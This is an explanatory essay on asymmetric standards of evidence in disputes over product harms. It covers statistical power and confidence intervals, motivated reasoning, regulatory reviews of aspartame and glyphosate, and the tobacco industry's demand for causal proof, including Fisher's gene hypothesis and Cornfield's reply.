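# Asymmetric standards of evidence in disputes over technology harms

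## What counts as evidence of harm and as evidence of safety

An asymmetric standard of evidence requires stronger or cleaner evidence for one conclusion than for its opposite, without a stated reason. In disputes over technology, the two conclusions are usually that a product harms its users and that it is safe. Critics have accused cigarette makers, gambling companies and social media platforms of demanding strict causal proof of harm while accepting much weaker grounds for safety, and the same dispute now extends to chatbots. Critics of these industries can also apply asymmetric standards. Identifying such a standard requires a few ideas from statistics and law.

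Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applied a mild form of this double standard in a written statement to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2024. He looked for proof of causation when discussing harm, but accepted suggestive evidence and teenagers' own reports when discussing benefit. In the statement, which appears in Meta's *Our Work to Help Provide Young People with Safe, Positive Experiences* (2024), he wrote that the existing science "has not shown a causal link" between social media use and worse mental health in young people, and that "teens tell us this is a positive part of their lives". He also cited the same report from the US National Academies of Sciences for both purposes, first as finding that the research did not support a conclusion of causal harm across the population, and then as suggesting that social media can bring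 young people significant benefits.

Zuckerberg did not write that Instagram is safe, which is a different claim from "nobody has shown a causal link." The claim that no link has been shown describes the state of research, and it is true of every product at launch, before anyone has studied it. The claim that a product is safe needs support from studies that looked for harm, could have detected any large enough to matter, and found little. A company can move from the first claim to the second within a paragraph, and listeners may make that inference even when the company doesn't.

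### Burden and standard of proof

The side that carries the burden of proof loses a dispute if the evidence is too weak to settle it. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a conclusion to be accepted. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) illustrates the standard with the two trials of O. J. Simpson. The accusers carried the burden in both, but a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, acquitted him, and a civil court, which requires only that the claim be more probable than not, found against him.

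The burden of proof can also affect a decision less openly. The British government announced no action on gambling advertising in its 2023 White Paper, and that September the responsible minister told a parliamentary committee that there was "little evidence" that exposure to advertising alone causes gambling harm. Newall, Allami and colleagues (2024), in *'No evidence of harm' implies no evidence of safety*, replied that it would be equally true to say that no evidence demonstrates the safety of gambling advertising. Their logic is right. The gap in the research favoured the advertisers only because the government had left the burden on those who alleged harm. If the gambling companies had carried the burden, the same gap would have counted against them. Newall and colleagues also argue that policy should not wait for proof of a direct causal link, since people who call the advertising safe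 have never had to meet that standard. That seems a good answer to the suggestion that the evidence determined the decision, but it doesn't settle which side should carry the burden, which is a question about fairness and consequences.

### From correlation to cause

Two things correlate when they tend to rise and fall together. One causes the other if changing it would change the other. The *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the science manual for US federal judges, starts with anecdotes, which don't establish even a correlation. Some children who live near power lines develop leukaemia, but so do some who don't, and finding a correlation requires comparing the two rates. People once blamed lung cancer on fumes from road tar because many patients lived near freshly tarred roads. Epidemiologists found that people exposed to tar fumes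 and people not exposed got lung cancer at similar rates, but that the disease was strongly correlated with exposure to cigarette smoke.

A correlation that remains after the comparison can still mislead. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome. HPV is the main cause of cervical cancer, but some researchers blamed another virus, herpes, because women with herpes develop the cancer more often than other women. Women with more sexual partners were more likely to catch both viruses. Reverse causation occurs when the outcome causes the exposure. If lonely teenagers turn to their phones for company, phone use and loneliness will correlate even if phone use doesn't make anyone lonelier.

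Both problems can also hide a real effect, which people tend to overlook in public arguments. Kaye and Stern give the example of aspirin, which helps prevent heart attacks. Sicker people are more likely to take it, so simply comparing people who take it with people who don't would understate the benefit. Similarly, a product will look safer than it is if it attracts unusually healthy people, or if people stop using it once it starts to hurt them. The warning that "correlation is not causation" therefore also applies to studies that find no correlation, and someone who raises it only against findings of harm is applying it selectively.

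In an observational study, researchers record what people already do. In a randomised trial, they assign people to the exposure at random, so that the groups differ only in exposure, apart from chance differences. Kaye and Stern judge causal conclusions from well-run randomised trials to be generally more secure, but they do not treat trials as the only way to reach such conclusions. In the 1850s the London physician John Snow found that two companies supplied water to overlapping districts, and that one of them had moved its intake to a cleaner stretch of the Thames. Nobody had assigned households to a company at random, but the split was close to random. In the next cholera epidemic, the death rate in homes with the cleaner water was less than an eighth of the rate in the others.

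Kaye and Stern argue that ordinary observational evidence can also support a causal conclusion if different research groups using different designs find the same association, if it persists after they allow for confounders, and if a causal explanation is more plausible than its rivals. The case that smoking causes lung cancer rests on evidence of this kind. So it is reasonable to demand causal evidence, but a demand for a randomised trial may be impossible to meet. For example, researchers can't assign children to use an app for a decade, even though they can assign adults to go without one for a month.

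### False alarms, misses and the size of a study

Even a perfect trial can give a wrong result by chance. A false positive is a conclusion that a product does harm when it does not. A false negative is a failure to find harm that exists, or a conclusion that there is none. Researchers usually guard against false positives with a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the product had no effect. They call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5%. Otherwise they call it a null result, meaning that the chosen test did not distinguish it from no effect. With this threshold, about one in twenty studies of a harmless product will produce a false positive.

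Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly plan for 80%, which, as Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results*, still leaves a 20% chance of missing the assumed effect. The usual conventions thus allow a false negative rate four times the 5% allowed for false positives, and many studies fall short of 80% power. Kaye and Stern describe the 5% level as simply a common convention. It does not account for who is harmed by each kind of error. In a dispute over a product, a false positive hurts the maker and the users who lose something useful, while a false negative hurts the users whom the product injures.

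Suppose that 2% of people who don't use a product become depressed in a given year, and that using the product raises the figure to 3%. The relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people, which here is 3% ÷ 2% = 1.5. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference. Suppose researchers then assign 1,000 people to use the product and 1,000 to go without, and happen to find exactly the true proportions, with 30 cases among users and 20 among non-users.

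Researchers can compute a 95% confidence interval from these data, which is the range of effect sizes conventionally treated as compatible with the data. (Intervals built this way cover the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples, but this doesn't mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of being right.) The interval here is 0.86 to 2.62. Because it includes 1, the study is a null result, and the maker could truthfully announce that the study found no significant difference. But the interval also includes a more than doubled risk. With 1,000 people in each group, the power to detect a relative risk of 1.5 is only about 30%, so researchers would miss a real increase of that size about seven times in ten. They would need about 3,800 people in each group to reach 80% power.

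| People in each group | Cases, users / non-users | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 / 20 | 1.5 | 0.86 to 2.62 |
| 2,000 | 60 / 40 | 1.5 | 1.01 to 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 300 / 200 | 1.5 | 1.26 to 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 20 / 20 | 1.0 | 0.54 to 1.85 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.92 to 1.09 |

Pooling two copies of the original study gives the row with 2,000 people in each group. Each study alone is a null result, but together they are significant evidence of harm. This is why *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* rejects "no evidence" as a description of a non-significant difference. Unless the estimate is exactly no effect, the data are at least weak evidence of an effect in one direction.

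The rows with a relative risk of 1.0 concern safety. In the smaller study, users and non-users had the same observed risk, yet the data can't exclude an 85% increase. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional p-value can provide evidence against "no effect" but never for it. To provide evidence of safety, researchers need to name the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes effects that large or larger. The surgical journal that published *Time to restrict the use of p-values in Acta Orthopaedica* requires this of any author who wants to report "no difference". If the largest acceptable rise in risk is 10%, the study of 50,000 meets this standard, but the study of 1,000 falls far short.

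A large project to repeat published cancer experiments counted 11 of 15 null results as successfully replicated because neither the original experiment nor the repeat found a statistically significant effect. Pawel and colleagues checked the same 15 against a generous margin for what counts as a negligible effect. Only four met that standard in both the original and the repeat, and the other eleven were inconclusive.

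No study, however large, can narrow its confidence interval to a single point, so nobody can prove that a risk is exactly zero. A critic of industry who demands proof of safety without saying how small a risk would be acceptable has set a standard that no product can meet.

### "Can I believe this?" and "must I believe this?"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes how people apply two standards of evidence without noticing. When they want a claim to be true, they ask "Can I believe this?", and they can find some supporting evidence for almost anything. When a claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?", and they can usually find a reason to reject it because hardly any study is beyond criticism.

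Dawson and colleagues tested the idea with a logic puzzle. In its classic form, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over E and 7, the only cards that could break it. Only about a fifth of people get this right, and most overlook the 7. The researchers gave 44 students a version in which the rule linked a personality trait to early death. Among students who had been told they had that trait, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the rest. In a second experiment, with 80 students and rules based on stereotypes, 52% chose correctly when the rule expressed a negative stereotype of their own group, compared with 16% when it did not.

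People who wanted to reject a claim became better at testing it, but they did not put the same effort into testing claims they welcomed. A company's motives are therefore a poor reason to dismiss its objections. A company with every reason to dislike a study may well be the one to find its real flaw, and that flaw deserves an answer. Dawson and colleagues add that people usually do accept an unwelcome conclusion once the evidence is solid. These were small experiments with students at one university, and they concern sincere reasoning. A company could also apply two standards on purpose, as a tactic, and a card puzzle could not distinguish that from sincere reasoning.

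*Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, shows how to test, without knowing someone's motives, whether they hold both sides' evidence to the same standard. Alexander imagines a government "Science Czar" who reviews research on the minimum wage. When economists bring him a significant result in its favour, he asks for a stricter threshold. They meet it, and he objects that the study was only correlational. They run a randomised trial across whole countries, and he worries about unpublished trials that found nothing. Each objection is sound, but he then declares the debate over when someone brings him a non-significant trend in the other direction from six restaurants in Ohio.

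The czar's treatment of the first team is not enough to show what Alexander calls an isolated demand for rigor. Detecting that fault requires seeing how the same person judges evidence for the opposite conclusion. Alexander does not object to people who are strict about everything, such as the statistician Cosma Shalizi. In a product dispute, the test is to apply the same rule to evidence for the opposite conclusion. If a survey of users is too weak to show harm because it relies on self-reports, then a survey of satisfied users is too weak to show benefit for the same reason.

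### When unequal standards are legitimate

Some differences in standard pass that test because there is a reason for them. One reason is that one of the two errors may be worse than the other. Criminal courts demand more proof than civil courts because convicting an innocent person is an especially grave mistake. Withdrawing a heart drug on a false alarm could kill patients, whereas withdrawing a toy with a dozen substitutes would do little damage, so it makes sense to want firmer evidence of harm before withdrawing the drug. These consequences affect the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a given measure is worth taking, but not what a study found. Someone can coherently hold that the evidence of harm is moderate and doesn't justify a ban, but not that the same evidence is worthless because a ban would be expensive.

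Prior evidence can also make one conclusion less likely from the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new data, multiplies the odds on a claim before a study by the Bayes factor to give the odds after it. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the claim is true than if it is false. Two people who start with different odds can therefore read the same study in good faith and reach very different beliefs. If a study has a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of harm, someone who thought harm and no harm equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of harm at about 91%. Someone who had put it at 1 in 100 on the basis of earlier research should now put it at about 9%.

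A company with a long record of reassuring research has a fair reason to treat one alarming study with caution, but only if the earlier studies could have found the harm. Even many underpowered null results barely change the odds that a technology is harmful. Anyone who discounts a lone finding of harm because it contradicts ten earlier studies must also discount a lone reassuring study that contradicts ten alarming ones.

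The complaint is against asymmetry that is hidden or unexplained. A company might say that it considers harm unlikely, name the research behind that view, and explain that it wants strong evidence before removing something many people value. Others can then check the research and dispute how valuable the product is. If the company says only that harm is unproven and points to happy customers, others have nothing to check. The same complaint applies to a campaigner who rejects an industry study for having only 200 participants and then relies on a study of 150.

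## How safety reviewers have judged studies that found harm and studies that found none

Safety reviews show how regulators judge evidence on both sides, because they give reasons for relying on some studies of a product and setting others aside. In *Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm*, van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani (2025) make the most direct attempt to measure the asymmetry. They examined official reviews of a family of fungicides, the sweetener aspartame, the weedkiller glyphosate and a genetically modified maize. They conclude that regulators in Europe and the United States routinely accepted flawed evidence of safety while searching evidence of harm for any reason to dismiss it. These reviewers worked for public bodies, so any double standard was not confined to the companies selling the products.

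### Aspartame

In December 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) announced that aspartame is safe at current levels of exposure, after its expert panel had reviewed the research. Millstone and Dawson (2019), in *EFSA's toxicological assessment of aspartame*, sorted the 154 toxicity studies in the panel's report by whether they pointed to possible harm and whether the panel treated them as reliable. The panel treated 62 of the 81 studies that pointed to no harm as reliable. It treated all 73 studies that pointed to possible harm as unreliable.

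Unequal totals don't prove that the panel applied unequal standards, because if aspartame is harmless, the studies that suggest otherwise must have gone wrong, and a fair panel would reject many of them. Millstone and Dawson accept that a fair review need not produce equal numbers, so they also compared the panel's reasons. For example, two studies looked for damaged chromosomes in rodents, and neither measured how fast the cells were dividing, which is a check on whether the dose was poisoning them. The panel called the study that found no damage "sufficiently robust". It discounted the one that found damage, partly because of the missing measurement, and also objected that the animals in that study had received a mixture of aspartame and another sweetener. The panel also relied on reassuring experiments with only four or five animals in each group, which could easily have missed a real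 effect.

Kass and Lodi (2020) replied for EFSA with different figures in a *Letter to the editor regarding the article ‘EFSA’s toxicological assessment of aspartame’*. By their count, the panel had treated as unreliable 27 of the 78 studies that found no adverse effects (35%) and 16 of the 37 that found some (43%). On these figures, the panel was only slightly more likely to treat a study as unreliable when the study found harm.

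Millstone and Dawson supported their numbers by listing every study and how they had classified it. Kass and Lodi did not list which studies they had put in which group. They described their criteria in a few sentences, saying that they counted only primary sources relevant to the risk assessment and considered each study's limitations, its biological relevance and how the panel had used it. They referred readers to the panel's original report for details of the studies. Millstone and Dawson then sent EFSA a form that listed the studies and had a blank column for EFSA's own classifications. According to van Zwanenberg and colleagues, EFSA had not responded as of 2025.

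In *Why did EFSA not reduce its ADI for aspartame* (2020), Millstone and Dawson also asked why the panel left the acceptable daily intake unchanged if it believed 21 studies that found harm. The panel had set the limit for people at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day by taking 4,000, a dose that did animals no observable harm, and dividing it by a safety factor of 100. By Millstone and Dawson's count, only five studies found harm solely above 4,000, so at least 16 of the 21 found it at or below that dose. EFSA had offered a possible answer in a 2014 letter, which described the harmful effects as "typically" occurring above the no-harm dose. If that is right, the panel could have believed those studies and still kept the limit. The dispute is then about the doses in particular studies, which anyone could check if EFSA published its list.

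Millstone and Dawson's count has weaknesses too. When the panel did not say whether it trusted a study, they had to infer this from the panel's discussion. They counted a study as pointing to harm if even one measurement looked adverse. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a study that takes 20 independent measurements of a harmless substance has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, so a panel would be right to discount many isolated findings. Millstone and Dawson also counted studies that found harm only above 4,000 milligrams as finding none, which excluded from the harm group some of the studies most likely to have found harm reliably.

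Thirteen of the studies came from a set by the original manufacturer, G. D. Searle, and Millstone and Dawson consider that set too badly conducted for anyone to rely on. Yet they count six of the thirteen among the 73 studies that the panel discounted. The panel's handling of the thirteen still looks uneven, since it rejected all six that pointed to harm but accepted five of the seven that did not. Comparing studies with similar problems in this way gives better evidence of a double standard than comparing the totals.

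### Glyphosate

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that it was not likely to be. The two agencies disagreed most sharply about genotoxicity, the capacity to damage genetic material.

EPA staff summarised 65 genotoxicity studies of glyphosate in a 2016 memo. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues, drawing on *Genotoxicity Assays Published since 2016 Shed New Light on the Oncogenic Potential* (Benbrook, Mesnage and Sawyer, 2023), report that the staff gave reasons for placing little weight on 19 of the 21 studies that had found genetic damage, but accepted all 44 that had found none. The staff commented on only one of those 44, noting that the paper did not explain why its glyphosate was just 62% pure.

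Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which reviewed glyphosate for the European Union, discounted 48 of the 49 studies that had found genetic damage and 3 of the 60 that had not. The one finding of damage it accepted came from a company's own study. The institute noted flaws in all 48 of the discounted studies that had found damage, but it also noted flaws in 18 of the studies that had found none and still accepted 15 of those. Among published studies, it accepted all 16 that had found no damage and rejected all 48 that had found some. This counts against one possible explanation for the difference, which is that most of the studies that found damage were academic and that published academic studies follow official test guidelines less closely than company studies do.

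According to a plagiarism analysis for the European Parliament, the institute copied its section on the more recent published studies word for word from a submission by Monsanto, a maker of glyphosate. For those studies, the count therefore reflects Monsanto's judgement of the evidence, which the institute adopted.

| Review | Source of the count | Discounted, of studies that found harm | Discounted, of studies that found none |
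|---|---|---|---|
| Aspartame, EFSA panel | Millstone and Dawson | 73 of 73 | 19 of 81 |
| Aspartame, EFSA panel | Kass and Lodi | 16 of 37 | 27 of 78 |
| Glyphosate, EPA | Benbrook and colleagues | 19 of 21 | 0 of 44 |
| Glyphosate, German institute | van Zwanenberg and colleagues | 48 of 49 | 3 of 60 |

The EPA and IARC also started from different evidence. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted 95 company-commissioned tests of glyphosate and products containing it, and 94 found no genetic damage. IARC's main tables included 118 tests, mostly from published research, and 83 found damage.

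The two groups ran different tests, which explains part of this contrast but probably not all of it. Of the 95 company tests, 51 used bacteria, and bacterial tests of glyphosate rarely find damage whoever runs them. Only one of the seven published bacterial tests did. More than half of the published tests looked for direct DNA damage, but only two company tests did. But both groups often tested live mammals for micronuclei, small fragments that break away from chromosomes. On Benbrook's figures, 1 of 29 of these company tests found damage, compared with 9 of 19 published ones.

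Academics may also have left some null results unpublished, and Benbrook notes that nobody knows how many tests either group withheld. He also found dozens of company tests that had shown some damage but that their authors reported as negative, for instance because they considered the dose excessive. Sponsors can influence both which tests are run and how the results are interpreted.

The EPA's defenders have answers to some of these criticisms. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, quotes a 2019 document in which the EPA called its evaluation "more robust" than IARC's because IARC considers only published data. The EPA also asked a narrower question, focusing on glyphosate itself at doses relevant to people, whereas IARC asked whether glyphosate or products containing it could cause cancer at any dose. Kier and Kirkland's *Review of genotoxicity studies of glyphosate and glyphosate-based formulations*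 (2013), which Monsanto commissioned, reports overwhelmingly negative results in "well-conducted" tests of several standard types. This is a good argument if Kier and Kirkland judged the quality of the tests without regard to their results, but critics dispute that they did.

An uneven review can still reach the right answer. Smith-Roe, Swartz and colleagues ran the same tests on glyphosate and 13 commercial products containing it, using bacteria and human cells, for the US National Toxicology Program (*Evaluation of the herbicide glyphosate, (aminomethyl)phosphonic acid, and glyphosate-based formulations*). They found no genetic damage from glyphosate alone, but some from the products or from other weedkillers in them. Tests on cells cannot settle whether a product causes cancer in people, but these results support the EPA's view of glyphosate itself. They also give some support to IARC's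 decision to consider the products that people spray.

### Four kinds of asymmetry

Van Zwanenberg and colleagues distinguish four ways a review can be uneven, one of which is scrutinising some studies more closely than others. In the late 1980s a British government committee reviewed a family of fungicides that break down into a chemical called ETU. It examined five studies in which ETU had caused tumours in rodents, and argued that the tumours were due to chance or irrelevant to people. It reported seven reassuring studies of the fungicides without comment. It left out three other reassuring studies and all seven studies in which the fungicides themselves had caused tumours.

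Reviewers can also hold a flaw against a study that found harm while overlooking the same flaw in a study that found none. The clearest example is the case of maize engineered to produce an insecticidal toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Regulators wanted to know whether the maize would harm useful insects such as the green lacewing, which eats pests. In the standard test, lacewing larvae fed moth eggs coated with the toxin suffered no harm. Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues pointed out that the larvae pierce eggs and suck out the contents, so they would probably swallow little of the coating. When her team gave larvae the toxin directly, or fed them caterpillars raised on the maize, more of the larvae died.

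European, British and US reviewers objected that these laboratory conditions were unrealistic, and some complained that too many insects had died in the control group. But the tests that found no harm were also done in laboratories, and in some of them even more of the control insects died. In 2001 the EPA's own Scientific Advisory Panel complained that the agency had dismissed Hilbeck's data "based on standards that were not applied to all the work reviewed". It also pointed out that deaths among the young insects had risen by 30%, and thought the EPA should have recognised a potential hazard. The panel's complaint is stronger evidence of a double standard than an outside critic's would be, because the panel's job was to oversee the quality of the agency's science. The laboratory deaths alone could not show that the maize harms lacewings in the field, and the panel did not claim that it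 does.

A third asymmetry concerns the evidence behind a criticism. The fungicide committee speculated, without evidence, that ETU caused liver tumours in mice either by killing liver cells, which happens only at high doses, or through a process that does not occur in people. US regulators had noted that one of the mouse studies found no such cell death, and a manufacturer had looked for the other process without finding it. Yet the committee raised no objection to a reassuring study with only ten rats in each group. One control rat had developed a tumour, so at least six of the ten rats in a treated group would have needed tumours for the difference to be statistically significant. US regulators had rejected that study as unreliable for this reason.

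Finally, reviewers may draw unequal inferences from the whole body of evidence, calling a product safe on limited evidence but requiring more to call it unsafe. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues think this can be scientifically reasonable, because no experiment determines how much evidence is enough. Drug regulators, for example, may restrict a medicine after one good study finds a serious side effect, but require several large trials before accepting that it has none. The regulators state this difference openly and give reasons for it. The fungicide, sweetener, weedkiller and maize reviewers neither stated nor explained their unequal standards, and they had already judged the individual studies unevenly.

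According to the paper, the other asymmetries are scientifically defective because science requires equal scepticism towards all results. A small sample is a weakness whether or not the study found harm.

### When closer scrutiny is reasonable

That principle is too strict about how closely reviewers should check results. Suppose researchers test 1,000 chemicals, of which 50 are harmful, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. They will correctly flag about 40 chemicals as harmful and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of the findings of harm are wrong. Only about 10 of the 912 findings of no harm are wrong. A reviewer with limited time should spend most of it checking the findings of harm.

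If instead half of the chemicals are harmful and the tests have only 30% power, there will be 150 true alarms and 25 false ones, and 350 of the 825 reassuring results will be wrong. The reviewer should then concentrate on the reassuring studies. So reviewers can be rational to scrutinise surprising results more closely, if they explain why the results are surprising. But that doesn't excuse ignoring a flaw they have seen, as the German institute did with 15 reassuring studies.

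However, the same flaw can matter more in a study that found harm than in one that found none, or the reverse. Using too few animals can explain well why a study missed an effect, but it explains less fully why a study found one. Contamination with another toxic chemical could explain a false finding of harm, but rarely a false finding of no harm. The fair test is whether the flaw could have produced the study's result, and reviewers who apply it will sometimes treat two studies with the same flaw differently.

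The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues chose theirs partly because they already knew them, and do not claim they are fully representative. Millstone was also a party to the aspartame dispute, having sent EFSA a dossier in 2011 that attacked the manufacturer's studies. The paper includes no review that treated both sides evenly or leaned towards finding harm. It gives good reason to think this kind of asymmetry has occurred in several agencies over several decades, but it cannot show how common it is. A stronger test would have independent scientists judge the methods of the studies in a random sample of reviews, without seeing the results.

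### A checklist for spotting an asymmetry

These questions apply equally to companies, regulators and campaigners. A bad answer shows that someone judged the evidence unevenly, but their conclusion may still be true.

1. **Scrutiny:** Did they look equally hard for flaws in studies that found harm and in studies that found none? If not, did they give a good reason?
2. **Criticisms:** When they rejected a study for a flaw, did they accept a study on the other side with the same flaw, even though it could equally have produced that result?
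3. **Basis:** Did they have evidence that the flaw affected the result, or only a suggestion that it might have? Did they require the same of objections to the other side?
4. **Inference:** How much evidence did they require before concluding "harmful", and how much before concluding "safe"? Did they state any difference openly and justify it?

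## Demanding causal proof: the tobacco industry and the link with cancer

Cigarette companies maintained until the late 1990s that nobody had proved smoking causes disease. Some of their early objections were reasonable, and one of the best statisticians of the twentieth century shared them. But the companies kept asking for proof after researchers had answered those objections, and they found a reason to reject every kind of study anyone could carry out.

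### The evidence of the 1950s

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the rise, and researchers suspected both tobacco and polluted air of causing the rest. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a cancer-free patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital.

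Nearly all the men smoked, but only 2 of the 649 with lung cancer were non-smokers (0.3%), compared with 27 of the 649 without it (4.2%). If smoking and lung cancer were unrelated, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million. Among the smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it.

The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, so they might have recorded more smoking for those patients. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers were biased, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer. Doll and Hill also ruled out reverse causation, because the patients had started smoking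 before their symptoms began. They could not think of a common cause that would lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer 20 to 50 years later, and they concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing the disease.

In *When truth is unwelcome* (2005), Thun recounts that Doll was surprised by the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and doctors to accept the result. Case-control studies depend on what sick people remember, so Doll and Hill went on to do a cohort study, in which researchers record people's habits first and then track who falls ill. They followed 40,701 British doctors. In the first four and a half years, 1,714 of the men aged 35 and over died, 84 of them from lung cancer. The US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, reported the death rates in an article for American doctors, *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959).

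| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 |
| Light | 47 | 6.7 |
| Moderate | 86 | 12.3 |
| Heavy (more than 25 cigarettes a day) | 166 | 23.7 |

Doctors who gave up smoking had a lower risk of lung cancer than those who continued, and the drop was largest among those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. Two large American cohort studies also linked cigarettes with the disease.

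### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954, a group of cigarette companies and tobacco trade associations ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), in more than 400 American newspapers. Smokers were frightened by news that researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin. The advertisement said that according to "distinguished authorities" there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. It also said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." The sponsors required proof of harm but offered only their own belief as evidence of safety. They added that critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease over 300 years and had abandoned each charge "for lack of evidence", as if this showed that tobacco was safe.

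The sponsors rejected the mouse experiments as inconclusive, and objected that the statistics on people could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. Doll and Hill had already partly answered this objection by comparing patients of the same age and sex in the same hospitals. Anything all the patients shared, such as London's air, could not explain why those with lung cancer smoked more.

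Some of the industry's own scientists took the evidence more seriously. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the literature in 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist reported that all but one of the experts he had met in the United States and Canada believed smoking causes lung cancer. Some executives may still have sincerely doubted the link. An industry lawyer later recalled that many executives had expected in 1953 that researchers would eventually disprove it.

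### Fisher's gene

R. A. Fisher, who invented much of the statistics that scientists use to analyse experiments, made the best scientific objection to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. He smoked and was a consultant to the tobacco manufacturers, but neither fact makes his argument wrong. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), a pamphlet of letters and lectures, he accepted that smoking and lung cancer were correlated and that there was a good case for further investigation, but he objected to treating the matter as settled. He thought that some genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, in which case smokers would get lung cancer more often than non-smokers even if cigarettes were harmless.

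Fisher looked for evidence that genes influence smoking. If they do, identical twins should have more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. In the data on German men that he published in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (about half). A critic suggested that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data on mostly female twins. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, a similar proportion to the 5 of 26 raised together.

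Fisher also had an answer to the findings that heavier smokers had more cancer and that people who quit had less. If the gene that raised the risk of cancer also created a craving for tobacco, people with it would tend to smoke more and find it harder to stop. The heaviest smokers would then get the most cancer, and quitters less, even if smoking had no effect. Fisher therefore considered these findings a repetition of the original correlation, not independent evidence that smoking caused cancer.

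The twin data were evidence that genes influence smoking, but not that the same genes influence lung cancer, let alone strongly enough to explain the difference in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers. Fisher also argued that lung cancer was rising faster among men, although the number of women smoking had grown much more. But Doll and Hill had already noted that most women old enough to be at high risk of cancer had never smoked or had started only recently. If lung cancer takes decades to develop, any cases caused by recent smoking would appear later.

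Fisher relied most heavily on a puzzle in Doll and Hill's data. They had found that inhaling seemed to make no difference, and Fisher calculated that the lung cancer patients had inhaled less often than the others. In *Inhaling*, he wrote that even equal cancer rates among inhalers and non-inhalers would be "a fair knock-out" for the idea that inhaled smoke was to blame. Although a failed prediction does count against a theory, Fisher was rejecting this one with an observational result significant at about the 1% level, after refusing to accept far stronger observational results in its favour. Confounding could have affected the inhaling result too, for instance if people with damaged lungs stopped inhaling because it made them cough. In *Lung Cancer and Smoking*, a reader who wrote to The Spectator could find only a study of 1,400 patients in which inhaling seemed to have no effect either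 way. Larger studies later found more lung cancer among smokers who inhaled deeply.

A columnist in The Spectator (1959) recommended Fisher's pamphlet and told readers that there was "no evidence that smoking causes lung cancer" and that lung cancer might just as well cause smoking. Fisher had argued that other explanations remained possible, but the columnist treated them as equally likely.

### How strong would the gene have to be?

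In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out what would have to be true for Fisher's explanation to hold. Their paper, *Smoking and lung cancer*, includes a short proof that still underlies much of the analysis of hidden confounders.

Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and that a gene accounts for the whole difference. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. Let a be the rate of lung cancer among people with the gene, and b the lower rate among people without it. The rates among smokers (R₁) and non-smokers (R₀) are then:

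R₁ = p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

R₀ = p₀a + (1 − p₀)b

Multiply the first equation by p₀ and the second by p₁, then subtract the second from the first. Everything containing a cancels, leaving p₀R₁ − p₁R₀ = b(p₀ − p₁). The gene must be more common among smokers, so the right-hand side cannot be above zero. Rearranging gives:

R₁ / R₀ ≤ p₁ / p₀

The relative risk therefore cannot exceed the share of smokers with the gene divided by the share of non-smokers with it. If smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It must also multiply the risk at least ninefold, because the average risk among smokers cannot exceed the risk among people with the gene.

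If 80% of smokers had the gene, at most 9% of non-smokers could have it for it to explain a ninefold difference in lung cancer risk. Even that assumes nobody without the gene ever gets lung cancer. Under a less extreme assumption, the gene would have to be even more unevenly spread. If it multiplied the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers had it, 87% of smokers would need to have it to produce the same ninefold difference. The heavy smokers among the British doctors had about 24 times the risk of non-smokers, so even if all of them had the gene, no more than about 4% of the non-smokers could.

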